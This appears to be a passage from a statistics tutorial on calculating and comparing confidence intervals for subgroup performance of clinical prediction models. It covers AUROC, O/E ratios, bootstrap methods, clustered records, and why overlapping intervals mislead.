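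The upper limit is impossible for the same reason as with Wald. A common remedy is to calculate the interval on the logit scale, where the AUROC *A* becomes ln(*A*/(1 − *A*)) and the standard error is divided by *A*(1 − *A*). Converting the limits back gives 0.40 to 0.98. In simulations by Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014), reported in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve*, the plain interval had 89% coverage and the logit version at least 95% with 20 patients in each outcome class and a true AUROC of about 0.9. *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* (2022) found accurate coverage for the logit version with as few as 63 patients in total.

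Neither version works if the model separates the two classes perfectly. Every share is then 1 and both variances are zero, so the plain interval runs from 1 to 1 and the logit version requires dividing by zero. Perfect separation is common in small subgroups, even when the model is far from perfect.

Newcombe (2005), in *Confidence intervals for an effect size measure based on the Mann–Whitney statistic*, developed alternatives. The one usually recommended applies Wilson's logic to the AUROC. It keeps every possible true value *A* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed AUROC, using the standard error that *A* itself would produce:

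√(*A*(1 − *A*) × [1 + *k* × ((1 − *A*)/(2 − *A*) + *A*/(1 + *A*))]/(*m* × *n*))

In this formula, *m* and *n* are the numbers of patients with and without the outcome, and *k* is the average of *m* and *n*, minus 1. Software finds the limits by trial and error. For the nine patients above, the interval runs from 0.45 to 0.97. If a model perfectly separates ten patients with the outcome from ten without, the interval runs from 0.80 to 1. The method relies on an assumption about how the scores are distributed, which may fit badly if a model gives only a few distinct scores.

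Newcombe's interval needs only the AUROC and the two counts, so readers can calculate it for a published table that lacks intervals. The free R function *auc.nonpara.mw* (R Documentation) calculates AUROC intervals and also offers DeLong's method. Kottas and colleagues proposed a simpler formula that needs only the AUROC and the total number of patients. Its coverage fell to about 76% when one patient in ten had the disease, so it is a poor choice for most clinical data.

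Sutariya and Petersen switch from DeLong to Newcombe when a subgroup has 50 patients or fewer, or an AUROC of 1. It is safer to apply the size threshold to the smaller of the two outcome classes and to use Newcombe when that class has fewer than about 20 patients. Under their rule, a subgroup of 1,000 patients with eight deaths would still get a DeLong interval, although half of the formula would depend on those eight patients. *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (2009) tested this problem with models that predict loan defaults. With 15 defaults or fewer, an interval based on a normal approximation, as DeLong's is, had less than 95% coverage, and with fewer than 20 defaults, bootstrap intervals did even worse.

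### The O/E ratio

The O/E ratio cannot fall below 0 but has no upper limit, so its chance errors are lopsided. Taking the logarithm makes them roughly symmetrical. If *O* of *N* patients have the event, and *O* follows a binomial distribution, its variance is about *O*(1 − *O*/*N*). The variance of ln *O* is approximately that figure divided by *O*², so the standard error of ln(*O*/*E*) is:

√((1 − *O*/*N*)/*O*)

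The analyst multiplies the standard error by 1.96 and takes the exponential, then divides the ratio by the result to get the lower limit and multiplies to get the upper. In the earlier heart surgery example, the model predicted 50 deaths among 1,000 patients and 60 died, a ratio of 1.20. The standard error is √(0.94/60) = 0.125, and exp(1.96 × 0.125) = 1.28. The interval therefore runs from 1.20/1.28 = 0.94 to 1.20 × 1.28 = 1.53. Because it includes 1, the ten extra deaths could be due to chance. In a subgroup a fifth of the size, with 12 deaths and 10 predicted, the ratio is the same but the interval runs from 0.69 to 2.08.

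The formula treats the predicted total as fixed, although it would vary between samples of patients. It also fails when nobody has the event, because the logarithm of 0 is undefined and the standard error requires dividing by 0. This happens often in small subgroups when the outcome is rare. Some analysts leave the cell blank or add half an event. A simpler option is to calculate Wilson limits for the proportion *O*/*N* and multiply them by *N*/*E*. If none of 40 patients died and the model predicted two deaths, Wilson's upper limit for the death rate is 8.8%, and multiplying by 40/2 gives an O/E interval from 0 to 1.75. This result is compatible with a well-calibrated model. For the 60 deaths among 1,000, this method gives 0.94 to 1.53, the same interval as the logarithm formula.

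### Bootstrap intervals

The bootstrap replaces formulas with simulation and works for almost any measure, which makes it popular for subgroup tables. The percentile bootstrap has four steps:

1. Draw as many patients from the subgroup as it contains, at random and with replacement, so that some patients appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Calculate the measure in this resample.
3. Repeat both steps at least 1,000 times.
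4. Sort the results and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the limits.

Van Calster and colleagues used this method with 1,000 resamples to validate a model for ovarian cancer in 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumor. The AUROC was 0.91, with an interval from 0.89 to 0.93. Both outcome classes had many patients, so there is little reason to worry about the method here.

The "empirical" bootstrap, which many programs call "basic" or "reverse percentile", has the same first three steps but a different fourth. It assumes that the resamples scatter around the observed result in the same way as observed results scatter around the truth. If a model detects 9 of 10 cases, the percentile limits are 0.70 and 1.00. The low resamples are 0.20 below the observed 0.90, so the method concludes that 0.90 may itself be 0.20 below the truth, and sets the upper limit at 1.10. The high resamples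 are 0.10 above 0.90, so the lower limit is 0.80. In general:

lower limit = 2 × observed result − 97.5th percentile

upper limit = 2 × observed result − 2.5th percentile

These formulas can give limits below 0 or above 1. Cutting the upper limit off at 1 makes the table look better, but the lower limit of 0.80 is still much too high (the Wilson lower limit is 0.60).

André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, compared these methods on data from 19 models and 12 medical image classification tasks. For each combination of model and task, they fitted a smooth distribution to the model's outputs, treated it as the truth, drew thousands of samples from it, and counted how often each interval contained the true value. The basic bootstrap usually had the worst coverage. For accuracy in samples of ten, median coverage was close to 95% for Wilson,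 91% for the percentile bootstrap and 88% for BCa, a bootstrap that adjusts the percentiles for bias and skew. The differences were small above 25 patients. Analysts may be using BCa without having chosen it, because it is the default in SciPy, a widely used Python library.

A bootstrap cannot produce a kind of result that is absent from the data. If a model misses all five cases in a subgroup, every resample consists of five misses, so the percentile and basic intervals for sensitivity both run from 0 to 0, and the BCa interval cannot be calculated. The same happens when the model detects all five cases, when the AUROC is 1, and when the O/E ratio is 0. More resamples do not help. The results with the least data then appear to be the most certain in the table, and any rule that flags subgroups by comparing intervals will treat them as such. At least one published hospital audit used bootstrap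 intervals to set its flags.

Anglin proposes adding one success and one failure to the data before resampling. With 0 successes out of 5, the analyst draws seven results at a time from one success and six failures. The interval becomes 0 to 0.43, the same as Wilson's, so the method offers no advantage for sensitivity. It is more useful for measures without a formula for the interval, such as the F1 score, an average of sensitivity and positive predictive value. For F1, the analyst adds one patient to each of the four combinations of prediction and outcome. In Anglin's simulations, adding two of each was worse, and its coverage sometimes dropped to 25% in small samples with high true values.

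The AUROC is also undefined unless a sample includes patients with and without the outcome. If 3 of 60 patients in a subgroup have the outcome, about 5% of resamples contain none of them. Some programs then stop with an error. Others skip these resamples, as Bissoto and colleagues did. Skipping is harmless if it happens a few times in 1,000, but if it happens more often, the interval only describes samples with at least one patient with the outcome. Many of the remaining resamples contain only one of the three patients, sometimes drawn several times, and their AUROCs vary widely.

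When there are few patients, Sutariya and Petersen instead resample patients with and without the outcome separately, so that every resample has the original number of each. This works for the AUROC but not for the O/E ratio, because the number of observed events would be the same in every resample and the interval would leave out most of the chance error. Positive predictive value also depends on how many patients have the outcome, so that number should vary between resamples.

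### Several records per patient

All the methods so far assume that records are independent, but hospital data often contain several X-rays or admissions per patient. If pneumonia is faint on a patient's first image, the model may also miss it on the next three, so four images of one patient are less informative than one image from each of four patients. André and colleagues warn that ignoring this clustering generally makes intervals too narrow. The FDA gives the same warning in its draft guidance and recommends the bootstrap or formulas for clustered data.

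The size of the problem depends on the number of records per patient, *B*, and on the intraclass correlation, *ρ*, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between patients. It is 0 if a patient's records are no more alike than anyone else's, and 1 if the model is always right or always wrong for a given patient. The effective sample size, the number of independent records that would be equally informative, is:

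*n*/(1 + *ρ*(*B* − 1))

Suppose the 80 pneumonia images from the portable machine had come from 20 patients with four images each, and *ρ* was 0.3. The effective sample size would be 80/1.9 = 42. With that sample size and the same sensitivity of 72.5%, Wilson's formula gives an interval of 57.6% to 83.7%, compared with 61.9% to 81.1% before. With so few patients, the interval should be slightly wider still. Anglin multiplies the effective sample size by (1.96/*t*)², where *t* comes from Student's *t* distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of patients minus one. For 20 patients, *t* is 2.09, the effective sample size falls to 37, and the interval becomes 56.5% to 84.2%.

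These corrections can matter far more than the choice between Wilson and Clopper-Pearson. Anglin simulated 5 to 50 people with about 30 texts each, a true value of 90% and an intraclass correlation of about 0.11. Intervals that treated every text as independent had about 65% coverage. With 20 people, using the effective sample size alone raised coverage to 93.0%, and adding the *t* correction raised it to 94.7%.

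Estimating *ρ* is hard in a small subgroup. Analysts can use the estimate from the whole sample, or they can avoid needing *ρ* by resampling patients instead of records. In that case, they draw patients with replacement and include all of a patient's records each time that patient is drawn. The rest of the procedure is the same as for the ordinary bootstrap, and it also fails when the results are all successes or all failures.

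A more cautious version also resamples the records within each patient. In Anglin's simulations with 20 people and about 30 records each, this gave 94.7% coverage, compared with 91.7% when only people were resampled. Both versions included an artificial person with one success and one failure. With about three records per person, which is closer to most imaging data, resampling only people was accurate enough and gave narrower intervals.

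One patient may have images both with and without the disease, so resampling the two classes separately for the AUROC would split that patient's records. The analyst should instead draw whole patients and report how many resamples had an undefined AUROC. Another option is to keep one record per patient, as Sutariya and Petersen did for their chest X-rays. They chose from the images with the most disease labels to reduce labeling errors. The intervals are then valid, but such a rule changes the case mix by favoring images with more disease. Choosing each patient's record at random avoids this.

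### Which method to use

The cut-offs of 20 and 10 in this table are rules of thumb. A suitable method gives an interval with coverage close to the stated level, but whether the interval is narrow enough to be useful depends on the number of events.

| Measure | Event count | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, specificity, predictive values | Any, including no successes or no failures | Wilson, or Clopper-Pearson for guaranteed coverage |
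| AUROC | 20 or more patients in the smaller outcome class | DeLong on the logit scale, or percentile bootstrap by outcome class |
| AUROC | Fewer than 20 in the smaller class, or an AUROC of 1 | Newcombe |
| AUROC | None in one class | Undefined; report the counts |
| O/E ratio | 10 or more events | Logarithmic formula |
| O/E ratio | Fewer than 10 events, including none | Wilson limits for *O*/*N*, multiplied by *N*/*E* |
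| Any measure with several records per patient | Count patients as well as records | Effective sample size for proportions; otherwise resample patients |

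## What overlapping and non-overlapping intervals prove

Many readers compare two subgroups by checking whether their confidence intervals overlap. If the intervals don't overlap and a few conditions hold, readers can conclude that the model performs differently in the two groups. Overlapping intervals don't show that it performs equally well in both, and readers who assume they do can miss a large gap.

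Schenker and Gentleman (2001), in *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap*, compared this overlap rule with the standard test. They showed that if two intervals don't overlap, the difference is always significant by the test, but it may also be significant if they do overlap. According to Cumming (2008), in *Inference by eye*, they found more than 60 articles in health science journals that had used the rule. In *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (2005), 473 published researchers in psychology, neuroscience and medicine adjusted a figure until two means looked just significantly different, and many had severe misconceptions about the intervals. Fisher (2026) still lists "overlap means no significant difference" among common false readings in a November journal editorial, *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation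 in Ecology and Evolution*.

### Why intervals can overlap when the difference is significant

Suppose a model has result *A* in one group and a lower result *B* in another, with standard errors SE₁ and SE₂. The interval for *A* starts at *A* − 1.96 × SE₁, and the interval for *B* ends at *B* + 1.96 × SE₂. They fail to overlap when the first number is larger than the second, which means:

*A* − *B* > 1.96 × (SE₁ + SE₂)

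A test at the 5% level uses the standard error of the difference itself. If the two groups consist of different patients, the difference is significant when:

*A* − *B* > 1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

The second threshold is always lower because the two standard errors combine like the short sides of a right-angled triangle, whose long side is shorter than the other two together. The overlap rule allows for *A* being far too high and *B* far too low at the same time. Two independent chance errors are rarely both that large and in opposite directions, so the rule is stricter than a test at the 5% level.

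If two subgroup estimates have equal standard errors, their 95% confidence intervals separate when the estimates differ by more than 3.92 of those standard errors. The difference is already significant at the 0.05 level above 2.77, so between these two values the intervals overlap even though *p* is below 0.05. When the intervals just touch, the difference is 3.92/√2 = 2.77 times its own standard error, and *p* is about 0.006.

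The following example has 200 patients with the disease in each group.

| Cases found in group A | Cases found in group B | Interval for A | Interval for B | Overlap? | *p* for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 (80%) | 140 (70%) | 74.5% to 85.5% | 63.6% to 76.4% | Yes | 0.02 |
| 160 (80%) | 132 (66%) | 74.5% to 85.5% | 59.4% to 72.6% | No | 0.001 |

In the first row, the standard errors are 2.8 and 3.2 percentage points. The observed gap of 10 points is significant because it exceeds 8.4 points, but the intervals still overlap because they would separate only at a gap of 11.9. In the second row, the gap of 14 points exceeds both thresholds. Both rows use the simple symmetric intervals from the derivation. Wilson's intervals differ by less than a percentage point and lead to the same conclusions.

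If group A stays at 160, the difference is significant when the model finds 143 or fewer cases in group B, but the intervals only separate at 135 or fewer. A reader who relies on overlap would dismiss a significant shortfall of 8.5 to 12 points when the count is from 136 to 143.

Lo (1994), in *Level of significance and power of two commonly used procedures*, gives a real example from fisheries research. Anchovies that matured in a laboratory produced an average of 8,910 eggs per batch (confidence interval 7,700 to 10,120), while those that matured at sea produced 6,800 (5,650 to 7,950). The two intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference, 441 to 3,779 eggs, excludes zero.

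### The rule's strictness depends on the group sizes

Subgroups often have much larger standard errors than their comparators. If *r* is the ratio of the two standard errors, intervals that just touch correspond to a difference of *z* times its own standard error, where:

*z* = 1.96 × (1 + *r*)/√(1 + *r*²)

*Comparing the overlapping of two independent confidence intervals* (Maghsoodloo and Huang, 2010) uses this formula to calculate the rule's false-positive rate, which is how often the intervals don't overlap when the true results are equal. It also gives a formula for the rule's power, the chance of detecting a true difference. The last column below shows the power calculated with that formula for a difference that a 5% test would detect 80% of the time.

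| Ratio of standard errors | *z* when intervals touch | False-positive rate | Power of the overlap rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.77 | 0.6% | 51% |
| 2 | 2.63 | 0.9% | 57% |
| 5 | 2.31 | 2.1% | 69% |
| 10 | 2.15 | 3.2% | 74% |

For sensitivity, the ratio is roughly the square root of the ratio of event counts. It is usually close to 1 for men and women. A ratio of 5 means the comparator has about 25 times as many cases as the subgroup, as might happen when a small ethnic group is compared with everyone else. The rule therefore applies different standards to different rows of the same table. It would flag a shortfall with a *p*-value of 0.015 in the small ethnic group, but not one in women with the same *p*-value.

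Simulations confirm that the overlap rule loses power. Lo drew pairs of samples from populations with known means and counted how often each method found a difference. With normally distributed data and no true difference, the overlap rule found one in about 0.5% of pairs and the interval for the difference found one in about 5%. With 30 observations per sample and a true difference of half a standard deviation, the overlap rule detected the difference in 18% of pairs and the interval for the difference detected it in 50%.

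### What non-overlap proves

If two valid 95% intervals don't overlap, *p* is below 0.05. This is true even if the two results are correlated, as they would be if the same patients had X-rays on both machines. When *c* is the correlation between the chance errors in *A* and *B*, the standard error of the difference is:

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × *c* × SE₁ × SE₂)

A correlation cannot be lower than −1, and at −1 the expression equals SE₁ + SE₂. The standard error of a difference therefore cannot exceed the sum of the two standard errors. When two intervals don't overlap, their estimates differ by more than 1.96 times that sum, so the difference is more than 1.96 times its standard error and *p* is below 0.05.

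Armstrong and Poirier also show, in the *Supplementary Information* to *Decoupling Visualization and Testing when Presenting Confidence Intervals* (2025), that the overlap rule and the significance test agree only when the correlation between the estimates is −1. Positive correlation makes the overlap rule even stricter relative to the test. With equal standard errors, two intervals can overlap by almost half their length when the difference is significant if the correlation is 0.5, and by more than 80% if it is 0.95.

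The proof assumes symmetric intervals and a test that uses the same standard errors as the intervals. Some tests for proportions calculate the standard error slightly differently, which can matter when *p* is close to 0.05. Wilson intervals aren't symmetric, but Cumming examined a wide range of pairs of proportions with asymmetric intervals and found that *p* was almost always between 0.004 and 0.01 when the intervals just touched. This held as long as neither proportion was more than about twice as far as the other from the point where the intervals touched.

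Non-overlap can mislead for several common reasons, the most basic being an invalid interval. Suppose a model finds all 10 cases in a subgroup and 270 of 300 in everyone else. The Wald intervals, 100% to 100% and 86.6% to 93.4%, don't overlap. Wilson's interval for the subgroup is 72% to 100%, which overlaps the interval for everyone else. Lo's simulations had a similar problem with counts of rare events, where the overlap rule's false-positive rate averaged 6% instead of 0.5%. The rate was highest in the smallest samples with the lowest means. The smallest had five observations from a distribution with a mean of 0.5, and about 8% of such samples are all zeros, which gives an interval with no width.

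Ignoring repeated records from the same patient also makes intervals too narrow. When two 95% intervals with equal standard errors just touch, the difference between the groups is 2.77 (√2 × 1.96) times its calculated standard error, more than the 1.96 needed for *p* < 0.05. If both groups have the same clustering, touching intervals therefore still mean *p* < 0.05 until the effective sample size falls to half the number of records. With four X-rays per patient, this happens at an intraclass correlation of about 0.33. If one standard error is five times the other, the margin is smaller, and touching intervals stop meaning *p* < 0.05 at an intraclass correlation of 0.13.

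The third problem arises when someone searches through many pairs, because the proof covers only one comparison chosen in advance. If a model performs equally well in six groups with equally precise estimates, at least one pair of intervals will not overlap in about 6% of evaluations. With ten groups, this rises to about 15%.

Readers also need to know what the bars in a figure represent. Some authors plot one standard error on either side of the result. These bars look like confidence intervals but are only about half as long. According to Cumming, when two such bars of equal length just touch, *p* is about 0.16.

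### Reading two intervals that overlap

Overlap alone doesn't show whether a difference is significant. But if the groups consist of different patients and one group's result lies inside the other group's interval, the difference is not significant. This is because the difference is then less than 1.96 times one group's standard error, and the standard error of the difference is larger than either group's. In the invented hospital's table, the sensitivity of 86.8% in men lies inside the women's interval of 76.6% to 87.6%, which agrees with the *p*-value of 0.26.

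One group's result can fall outside the other group's confidence interval without the two differing significantly, because this comparison ignores the chance error in the first group's result. In Lo's simulations, treating every such case as a difference gave a false-positive rate of 15% to 19%, depending on the type of data. The problem is smaller when the result comes from a much larger group. If a subgroup's standard error is five times its comparator's, checking whether the subgroup's interval contains the comparator's result gives a false-positive rate of about 5.5%.

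When the intervals overlap but neither contains the other group's result, as in the first row of the example with 200 cases per group, the reader has to calculate the difference and its standard error.

### Comparing a subgroup with the whole sample

Papers on the overlap rule usually assume two separate groups. A subgroup shares patients with the whole sample, so comparing the two needs its own calculation.

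Let *w* be the subgroup's share of the patients on whom the measure rests, which for sensitivity means its share of the cases. Suppose that results vary equally from patient to patient in every group, and let *s* be the standard error for the whole sample. The calculation has four steps:

1. The subgroup has fewer patients, so its standard error is *s*/√*w*.
2. The intervals touch when the subgroup's result differs from the whole sample's by 1.96 × (*s*/√*w* + *s*), which equals 1.96 × *s* × (1 + √*w*)/√*w*.
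3. The difference between the subgroup and the whole sample is 1 − *w* times the difference between the subgroup and its complement. Its standard error is therefore *s* × √((1 − *w*)/*w*).
4. Dividing the gap in step 2 by the standard error in step 3 gives *z* = 1.96 × √((1 + √*w*)/(1 − √*w*)).

This *z* is 2.7 for a subgroup with a tenth of the cases and 4.7 for one with half. The next table gives the *p*-value for a subgroup exactly at the threshold for being flagged under three rules. Under the third rule, the analyst flags a subgroup if its interval excludes the whole sample's result, and ignores the whole sample's interval. The *z* at that threshold is 1.96/√(1 − *w*).

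| Subgroup's share of cases | Intervals of subgroup and whole sample touch | Intervals of subgroup and complement touch | Subgroup's interval just reaches the whole sample's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.030 | 0.032 | 0.049 |
| 10% | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.039 |
| 20% | 0.0015 | 0.009 | 0.028 |
| 50% | 0.000002 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

The first rule is too strict for large subgroups, which makes it almost useless for them. Suppose a model finds 375 of 500 cases in women and 425 of 500 in men. Its sensitivity is 75% in women, 85% in men and 80% overall. The Wilson intervals are 71.0% to 78.6% for women, 81.6% to 87.9% for men and 77.4% to 82.4% for the whole sample. The intervals for women and men both overlap the interval for the whole sample, so the rule flags neither group. Yet the ten-percentage-point difference between women and men has a *p*-value below 0.0001.

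This is why the portable X-ray machine's interval fell only just outside the whole sample's interval, even though its *p*-value was about 0.0005. The machine had a fifth of the cases, and a group that size is flagged only if its *p*-value is below about 0.0015. A group with half the cases and the same *p*-value would not have been flagged.

The third rule comes much closer to a 5% test when the subgroup is small. A reader who has only the whole sample's result and the subgroup's interval should therefore check whether the subgroup's interval contains that result, and ignore the whole sample's interval.

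### Repairs and their limits

The best-known way to make a visual comparison of two intervals match a 5% test is to shorten the intervals. If the standard errors are equal, each interval should extend 1.96/√2 = 1.39 standard errors on either side of its estimate, which corresponds to an 83.4% interval. Two such intervals touch when *p* for the difference is 0.05.

Payton, Greenstone and Schenker (2003), in *Overlapping confidence intervals or standard error intervals*, examined this approach with algebra and simulations. Their recommendations are for situations without a standard test, and their example compares effective doses from separate dose-response studies. MacGregor-Fors and Payton (2013), in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, later tested the approach on log-normal data, which give asymmetric intervals. Across 48 simulated settings, confidence levels of 83% to 85% came closest to matching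 a 5% test. This result is relevant to the O/E ratio, whose interval is also symmetric only on a logarithmic scale.

Cumming's method keeps the usual 95% intervals and measures how much they overlap. If the overlap is no more than half the average length of the two facing arms, *p* is about 0.05 or less. In the example with sensitivities of 80% and 70%, the intervals overlap by 1.9 percentage points and the average arm is 5.9 points long, so the overlap is about a third of an arm and the difference is significant. *P* is roughly 0.2 when the overlap is one full arm, 0.01 when the intervals touch, and 0.001 when the space between them is half an arm.

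Both repairs become too lenient when the standard errors differ. The next table shows the largest *p*-value at which each method would indicate a difference, and the correct interval level.

| Ratio of standard errors | 84% intervals touch | 95% intervals overlap by half an arm | Level at which touching means *p* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.047 | 0.038 | 83.4% |
| 2 | 0.059 | 0.049 | 85.6% |
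| 5 | 0.098 | 0.084 | 90.4% |
| 10 | 0.124 | 0.108 | 92.7% |

Cumming limits the half-arm rule to intervals whose arms differ in length by no more than a factor of two, and for means also requires at least ten observations per group. For proportions, the limit on arm length means that one group can have at most about four times as many events as the other. A subgroup with less than about a fifth of the cases is therefore too small to compare with its complement in this way, which excludes many of the groups that audits are meant to protect. The portable machine has exactly a fifth of the cases and falls just outside the limit, because its facing arm is 8.6 points long, more than twice the fixed machine's 4.0.

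The 84% intervals have the same weakness, and Cumming warns that most people will assume an ordinary-looking error bar is a 95% interval, which makes every result seem more precise than it is. A subgroup table should still report 95% intervals, because readers also use them to judge how low the true sensitivity could be.

*Making the Error Bar Overlap Myth a Reality* (Corotto, 2020) explains how to construct comparison intervals, an idea of the statistician John Tukey. The analyst works out how far apart two results must be to differ significantly, then gives each result an arm half that long on either side. With two equally precise groups, the arms are again 1.39 standard errors long. The advantage of this method is that the analyst can start from a test that allows for many comparisons. In Corotto's example with eight groups, the arms are 2.23 standard errors long, longer than those of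 an ordinary 95% interval.

In Corotto's example, these arms reproduced the test results almost perfectly although the groups differed in size. Large imbalances are harder to handle because one group may need short arms for a comparison with a group of its own size and longer ones for a comparison with a much larger group, but a figure can show only one length for it. Cumming describes a method by John Sall that avoids this problem by drawing a circle around each result, with the arm of its 95% interval as the radius. The difference has a *p*-value of 0.05 when the circles cross at right angles, whatever their sizes. The method uses the triangle from the derivation above, but few readers of a clinical paper would know how to read the circles.

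Armstrong and Poirier propose running all the tests first, then choosing the interval level at which overlap agrees with as many of the results as possible. In an experiment about political bias with 30 pairs of estimates to compare, overlap of the 95% intervals disagreed with the test for seven pairs, while overlap at any level from 81.7% to 86.3% agreed for all 30. In another of their examples, with 78 comparisons, even the best level disagreed with the test for five. This approach is useful for a crowded figure. In a subgroup table with one stated comparator per row, authors who have already run the tests can instead add a column with the differences and their intervals.

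### Using the overlap rule as a strict screen

Some analysts use the overlap rule because it is strict. It requires no calculation and no knowledge of how the two results are correlated, which published tables rarely report. *Results from the first Kuwait National Bariatric Surgery Report*, a summary of a surgical registry, correctly tells readers that two rates differ if their intervals don't overlap, and that they can't conclude the rates differ if the intervals do overlap.

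The overlap rule's strictness also gives some protection against false flags when there are many subgroups. In 20 independent comparisons between equally precise groups with no true differences, the chance of at least one false flag is 64% with a 5% test and 11% with the overlap rule. For five equally precise groups compared in all pairs, the rule keeps that chance just under 5%. Cumming suggests using *p* < 0.01, which corresponds roughly to non-overlap, as an informal safeguard when a reader makes many comparisons.

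But analysts who use the rule this way don't control how strict it is. The threshold is about 0.006 for two equal groups, 0.03 for a very small subgroup and its complement, and 0.000002 for half the sample compared with the whole. If they need a stricter standard than 0.05, they can choose a lower threshold for a direct test, apply it to every row, state it in the protocol and adjust it for the number of comparisons.

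The overlap rule also misses more real gaps than a 5% test does. When the estimates for two groups are equally precise and the test has 80% power, the overlap rule has 51%, and the hospital would need about two-thirds more cases to raise its power to 80%. In an audit meant to find patients whom a model serves badly, a missed gap may do more harm than a false alarm that a second evaluation can correct. The Kuwait report explains that overlap doesn't settle whether groups differ, but readers of a table without such a note may take a missing flag as evidence of equal performance.

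Schenker and Gentleman accept the overlap rule for formal comparisons only if the analyst knows its weaknesses and lacks the information for a better method. That information is usually available for separate groups. Dividing the width of a symmetric 95% interval by 3.92 gives the standard error, and the analyst can use the two groups' standard errors to run an approximate test of the difference.

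## Testing the difference directly

To find out whether a model performs differently in two groups, an analyst should estimate the difference, calculate a confidence interval for it, and then test it. Suppose a subgroup's result is *A* and its comparator's is *B*, with standard errors SE₁ and SE₂. If the two groups consist of different patients, the calculation is:

difference: *d* = *A* − *B*

standard error of the difference: SE(*d*) = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

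interval for the difference: *d* ± 1.96 × SE(*d*)

test: *z* = *d*/SE(*d*)

If *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96, *p* is below 0.05. The interval is more useful than the *p*-value because it gives the range of gaps compatible with the data. The formulas assume that chance errors are roughly normally distributed, which is reasonable in large groups. In small groups, each measure needs its own adjustments.

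### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive values

The usual test for comparing two proportions is the two-sample *z* test, which calculates the standard error as if both groups had the same true value. The invented hospital's model detected 58 of 80 pneumonia cases on the portable X-ray machine and 282 of 320 on the fixed one, or 340 of 400 (85%) in total. If its true sensitivity were 85% on both machines, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.85 × 0.15 × (1/80 + 1/320)), or 4.5 percentage points. The observed difference is −15.6 points, so *z* is −3.5 and *p* is about 0.0005. The asterisk in the hospital's table is based on this test.

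An interval for the difference uses each group's own standard error because the true values may differ. The simple formula gives −26.0 to −5.2 points, but it has the same faults as the Wald interval for a single proportion.

Newcombe published a better method in 1998, which combines the two Wilson intervals:

lower limit = *d* − √((*A* − lower limit of *A*)² + (upper limit of *B* − *B*)²)

upper limit = *d* + √((upper limit of *A* − *A*)² + (*B* − lower limit of *B*)²)

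For the two machines, this gives an interval of −26.7 to −6.2 points. For women and men, the difference is −4.0 points, with an interval of −11.3 to 3.0. Software manuals often call this "Newcombe's method", a name they also use for his interval for a single AUROC, so authors should state which one they mean.

Fisher's exact test is safer than the *z* test when counts are small. A common rule is to use it if the expected number of successes or failures in either group is below five. Suppose a model misses 3 of 5 cases in a subgroup and 5 of 45 in everyone else. Fisher's test treats the total of eight misses as fixed and calculates the probability that at least three would fall in the subgroup if they were spread at random over all 50 cases, which is 2.4%. No outcome in the other direction is as improbable as the observed one, so the two-sided *p*-value is also 0.024. The *z* test gives 0.005,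 which greatly overstates the evidence.

Fisher's test tends to be too cautious. Small groups have few possible outcomes, so its false-positive rate is often well below 5%. The test also doesn't provide an interval for the difference, but Newcombe's method does. In this example, the subgroup's sensitivity is 49 percentage points lower, with an interval from 10 to 78 points. The data are good evidence of a shortfall but leave its size very uncertain.

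### AUROC

For the AUROC, the analyst calculates a DeLong standard error in each group and uses the general formulas. If a subgroup has an AUROC of 0.86 with a standard error of 0.03, and its complement has 0.92 with a standard error of 0.01, the difference is −0.06 with a standard error of 0.032. The interval runs from −0.122 to 0.002, and *p* is 0.06.

Many programs also offer a paired DeLong test, which compares two models on the same patients. Patients who are hard to classify tend to lower both models' AUROCs, so the chance errors are correlated and partly cancel in the difference. If each AUROC has a standard error of 0.03 and the correlation is 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.019. For two separate groups of patients, the errors are uncorrelated and it is 0.042. Sutariya and Petersen note that most of the literature on comparing performance covers the paired case, so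 analysts who follow it may choose the wrong test for subgroups.

Bissoto and colleagues compared each subgroup with its complement, using the independent-groups test for AUROC and the two-sample *z* test for sensitivity and specificity. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, sensitivity differed significantly in 7 of the 15 subgroups found by their algorithm and in 6 of the 17 defined by recorded characteristics. AUROC differed significantly in only one subgroup in all their experiments. This suggests that many of the gaps come from the operating point, although a non-significant difference in AUROC doesn't prove that the model ranks patients equally well in both groups.

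The DeLong test fails if the model separates the outcome classes perfectly in one group. Suppose a model has an AUROC of 1 in a subgroup of ten patients with the outcome and ten without, and an AUROC of 0.90 (0.87 to 0.93) in everyone else. The test gives a *z* of about 6.5, so the model appears to perform significantly better in the subgroup. Newcombe's limits for the subgroup are 0.80 to 1. Combining these with the limits for everyone else in his formula for a difference gives an interval of −0.10 to 0.13, which includes zero, so these 20 patients are not evidence of a difference.

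### The O/E ratio and calibration

Analysts should compare two O/E ratios on the logarithmic scale, where the difference between them is the logarithm of their ratio. Suppose that in the earlier heart surgery example, the model predicted 20 deaths among the 400 women and 30 among the 600 men, and 30 patients died in each group. The O/E ratio is then 1.5 for women and 1.0 for men, so the ratio of the two is 1.5.

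| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| O/E ratio | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.06 to 2.12 | 0.71 to 1.42 |
| Standard error of ln(O/E) | 0.176 | 0.178 |

The logarithms differ by 0.405, with a standard error of 0.25, so *z* is 1.62 and *p* is 0.10. The interval on the logarithmic scale runs from −0.085 to 0.895. On the original scale, the women's ratio is 1.5 times the men's, with an interval from 0.92 to 2.45.

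A logistic regression with a group-by-prediction interaction can detect differences in calibration that cancel out in the O/E ratio. The analyst converts each predicted risk to log-odds, ln(risk/(1 − risk)), and fits this model to the patients in both groups:

log-odds of the outcome = *a* + *b* × *L* + *c* × *G* + *e* × *G* × *L*

*L* is the log-odds of the predicted risk, and *G* is 1 for patients in the subgroup and 0 for patients in the comparator. The calibration slope is *b* in the comparator and *b* + *e* in the subgroup, so a test of *e* tests whether the slopes differ. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme.

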